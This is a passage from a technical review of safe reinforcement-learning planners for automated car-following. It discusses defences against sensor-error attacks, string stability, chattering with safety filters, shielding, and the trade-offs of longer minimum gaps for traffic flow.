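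Judging by the same task, defensive training worked by restoring the car's safety margin. Without errors, the defended car scored 498 points, compared with 561 for the original. Under the reward-raising attack, its score rose to 552, with almost no violations. It had apparently learned to drive slowly enough that even the worst errors only brought it up to about the original car's usual speed.

Elsewhere, in all three Circle tasks, the defence reduced the reward by between a third and a half. In three of the six tasks, the average cost under the worst attack was still above 5. Defending a car on the road against such carefully chosen errors may be excessive, since sensor noise does not normally take the most harmful value.

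Training with random errors reduced the reward much less. For the car in the Run task, it cut the cost under random errors from 16.7 to 1.0 and lowered the reward by less than 1%. The drone's cost in the same task fell from 20.5 to 1.2, and its reward fell by about 1%. The ant benefited only slightly. The training did not protect against deliberate attacks, under which the car's cost was still about 184 per episode.

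Real sensor errors can fall between these two extremes. A misaligned radar might read every gap 2 m too long for a whole journey, so its errors would not average out as random ones do. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, studied errors that are linked over time and can grow from step to step. They argue that earlier defences fail against such errors because those defences treat each step separately.

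Their method trains a second network to estimate the highest total cost that errors could cause, and requires that estimate to stay within the limit. It also discourages regular patterns in the reward that an attacker could learn to exploit. In four tasks, it reduced costs under linked errors by up to 190.77 times and raised the reward by up to 1.34 times, though typical improvements were smaller.

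Researchers disagree about which defence is most reliable. Liu and colleagues found that training planners under attack protected them better than only penalising them for acting differently when their observations change slightly. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) found nearly the reverse with a different attack, so developers should test a defence against the errors they expect from the car's sensors.

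### Braking that grows along a line of cars

A short gap can also force cars far behind to brake hard. When the first car in a line slows slightly, the second may slow a little more, and the third more still. A line of cars is string stable if such disturbances shrink as they pass backwards, and string unstable if they grow.

A simple cruise controller shows how the following gap affects this. Suppose the follower's acceleration, after a delay $T$, is

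$$k_1\,(d - d_0 - h v_r) + k_2\,(v_f - v_r)$$

where $d$ is the gap, $d_0$ a standstill distance, $h$ the desired headway, $v_r$ the follower's speed and $v_f$ the leader's. The number $k_1$ sets how strongly the car corrects its gap, and $k_2$ how strongly it responds to a difference in speed. With no delay, regular swings in the leader's speed never grow, whatever their rhythm, if

$$k_1h^2 + 2k_2h \ge 2$$

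The left-hand side falls as the headway gets shorter, so a car that follows more closely has to respond more strongly to its leader to keep the line stable.

The next table adds a delay. It uses the two headways from the RSS examples, $k_1 = 0.1$ per second squared, and either a gentle response ($k_2 = 0.3$ per second) or a strong one ($k_2 = 0.8$). Where swings grow, the table gives the growth per car at the frequency where that growth is largest.

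| Response to speed differences | Headway | Delay of 0.5 s | Delay of 0.7 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 2.64 s | Swings shrink | Swings shrink |
| Gentle | 1.30 s | Grow by 17% per car | Grow by 21% per car |
| Strong | 2.64 s | Swings shrink | Grow by 12% per car |
| Strong | 1.30 s | Swings shrink | Grow by 12% per car |

At 17% growth per car, a 1 m/s swing in speed becomes nearly 5 m/s ten cars back. A controller that feels smooth at a long following distance can therefore destabilise a line of traffic if the driver selects the shortest setting. A stronger response prevents this growth at a delay of 0.5 s, but not at 0.7 s. Only the long headway with the gentle response prevents it at both delays.

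An RSS envelope can amplify braking in another way, by turning one car's mild slowdown into firm braking for the car behind. In the 79 m example, if the leader eases off from 30 to 29 m/s, a follower with no slack may have to brake at 4 m/s². With about 4.2 m of slack, the follower could slow to 29 m/s at a comfortable 1 m/s² without falling below the minimum distance.

Tests with a single learned follower can provide some evidence on string stability. Zhu, Wang and colleagues, for example, tested their planner behind 403 recorded leaders. Researchers could use such a test to check whether the follower's speed varied more than the leader's, separately for slow and fast swings. A test with several copies of the planner in a line would be more convincing, because a planner that handles ordinary leaders may react differently to the larger swings its own copies produce.

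A reward can also encourage stability directly, for example through the energy and acceleration terms that Lichtlé and colleagues used. A reward based only on the planner's own gap and speed does not encourage it to absorb braking by the car ahead.

### Chattering and dependence on the filter

A planner that repeatedly issues commands beyond the limit can make the car jerky even without any other fault. The filter corrects each command, the planner issues another, and the car oscillates near the limit, which engineers call chattering. At the 79 m minimum, going just 0.1 m/s faster than the leader raises the required distance by 0.8 m. If the filter then brakes at 4 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the required distance falls by 3.3 m, and a planner that tends to keep short gaps speeds up again.

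Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured chattering with a small drone. The drone was rewarded for following a figure of eight, but the permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so the reward encouraged it to leave the area. A safety filter predicted the drone's movement and changed each command only as much as necessary to keep it inside.

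Some planners trained with the filter on and lost reward for each correction, equal to its squared size times a weight. Others trained without the filter and had it added afterwards. The table gives results from simulation, where a perfect return is 250. The last column measures how abruptly the commands changed with the filter on.

| Training | Return with filter | Return after removing filter | Change in commands |
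|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

Adding a filter to a planner trained without one lowered its return from 222 to 200 and produced the roughest flight on average, though results varied widely. Training with the filter gave higher returns, but at the two smallest weights the planner came to depend on the filter, and its return fell from over 210 to 31 or less without it. The action aliasing that Markgraf and colleagues described could explain this dependence, since training with the filter does little to teach the planner which proposals would work without it.

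Raising the weight from 1 to 10 removed most of this dependence and halved the abruptness, but reduced the return by 1.6%. Raising it to 100 made flight only slightly smoother and reduced the return by another 4%. With the filter off, larger penalties led to fewer violations, but every version still broke the limits.

The pattern was similar in flights with a real drone. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 10 reduced the abruptness by 34% and the return by 3%. However, a planner trained without the filter but penalized 1 point per violation flew slightly more smoothly than any of the filter-trained planners, with nearly the same return as the best of them. Chattering can therefore be reduced without training with a filter. But the filter does prevent accidents during training. In simulation, unfiltered planners broke the limits in 67% to 83% of training steps, compared with about 0.2% for filtered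 ones.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also found that chattering decreased when the filter considered the planner's next two actions instead of one. A driving filter could, in the same way, begin a gentle correction before the car reaches its minimum distance. The slow-acting filter that Hegde and Bouroche used for motorway merging already does this by limiting how quickly slack can shrink.

A second study shows that a perfect safety record may be due entirely to the filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) built a shield that learns to predict how the system moves and estimates how uncertain those predictions are. Before each action, the shield checks whether a simple backup controller could bring the system to a known safe region afterwards. If not, the backup controller takes over.

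In all ten test tasks, the shielded system was completely safe by the end of training. Without the shield, the learned policy was still unsafe, even though its simulated practice runs had ended at the first violation, with no further reward. In the hardest task, which involved a hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller alone kept the robot upright and earned the full reward for doing so.

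Safety reduces the reward only where the reward favours going beyond the limit, as two of these tasks show. On a simulated road with a speed limit, a planner trained with a penalty for violations broke the limit in every test, yet received no more reward than the shielded planner (22.9 compared with 23.0). In a navigation task with an awkwardly placed obstacle, the penalised planner was never safe and received a reward of 34.2, while the shielded one received 22.9.

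The safety check can also slow the car's response. In a timing test by Goodall and Belardinelli on a pole-balancing task, looking five steps ahead took about 0.7 s, longer than the entire response time in the RSS example. Such delays are avoidable, since the drone's filter ran 25 times a second in real flights. But a developer has to include the filter's computing time in the response time the envelope assumes.

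### Does a wider limit only move the problem?

The simplest remedy for all these errors is a longer minimum gap. Adding even a few centimetres reduced the number of runs with a breach in Zhou and colleagues' cruise-control tests. The objection is that a planner whose reward favours short gaps will settle at the new minimum, still leaving no slack.

That is true of slack as the envelope defines it, but the physical gap to the car ahead has still grown. If the developer raises the minimum from 79 m to 88.5 m, a planner at the new limit can respond 0.2 s late without hitting the car ahead. The buffer fails only if the errors are larger than the developer allowed for, or if someone later treats it as unused space and shortens it. Oh and colleagues' advice to use the most permissive filter available encourages that shortening.

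The objection is stronger for chattering and string stability. If the car brakes just as hard at 88.5 m as it did at 79 m, the same jerky corrections occur at the longer distance. A developer could avoid this by using two limits, so that the car responds gently below 88.5 m and brakes firmly only below 79 m, much as the guarded state triggers preparation before an emergency response. The planner may still settle near the outer limit, but crossing it would no longer cause abrupt braking.

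Another option is to reward slack and leave the limit where it is. The slack reward must exceed the multiplier from constrained optimisation, which is the rate at which the planner's reward rises as the gap shortens at the limit. With the toy reward $-h - 1/h$ and a 1.30 s minimum, that rate is about 0.41 per second, and a smaller slack reward has no effect. At 0.5 the planner keeps 3.4 m of slack at 30 m/s, and at 0.6 it keeps just over 8 m, which is about what a 0.2 s delay requires at this setting.

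Some evidence from recorded traffic suggests that rewarding a longer gap makes a planner safer. Zhu, Wang and colleagues rewarded headways close to 1.26 s, and their planner was in danger of a collision much less often than the human drivers. The planner had no safety envelope, so the result doesn't show how rewarding a suitable distance interacts with a limit.

A fixed buffer and a fixed slack reward both require the developer to guess how large the errors will be. Training with realistic disturbances instead lets the planner learn how much room it needs, and it could keep more where its sensors are less reliable. Liu and colleagues gained protection with little downside by training with random errors, which suggests starting with those, then adding the lasting errors and delays that engineers measure on the car.

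### Traffic flow and cut-ins

Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a full lane can carry. With 5 m cars at 30 m/s, increasing the gap from 79 m to 88.5 m lowers the maximum flow from about 1,290 to about 1,155 cars an hour, or 10%. With the 6 m/s² setting, covering the same delay requires increasing the gap from 39 m to about 47 m, which lowers the maximum flow by 16%. On a road that is not full, the longer gap has almost no effect on flow.

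These figures assume every car holds a steady gap. In a string-unstable line, speed swings grow from car to car and could slow traffic enough to cancel the benefit of shorter gaps. *Vision Zero* argues that a variant of RSS can prevent most front-to-rear crashes without reducing throughput, so regulators may not have to choose between safety and throughput. Whether that holds for a given planner depends on how precisely it follows the car ahead and how quickly it responds.

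Other drivers may also move into a longer gap. In the truck data, cut-ins became more likely above 23.5 m, and both 79 m and 88.5 m are far beyond that. The extra 9.4 m adds about 0.3 s to the time lost with each lasting cut-in, for a total of 3.1 s. Ten such cut-ins in an hour of driving would delay the car by about 31 seconds, less than 1% of the hour.

The effect on safety is harder to judge than the lost time. Each cut-in leaves the automated car with a short gap, so a buffer that attracts many more cut-ins could create more dangerous situations than it prevents. But a driver who enters a longer gap can leave more room on both sides. Developers could settle this by running the same planner with both minimums in traffic that reacts realistically to open space, and comparing how much time the car spends below the original 79 m limit.
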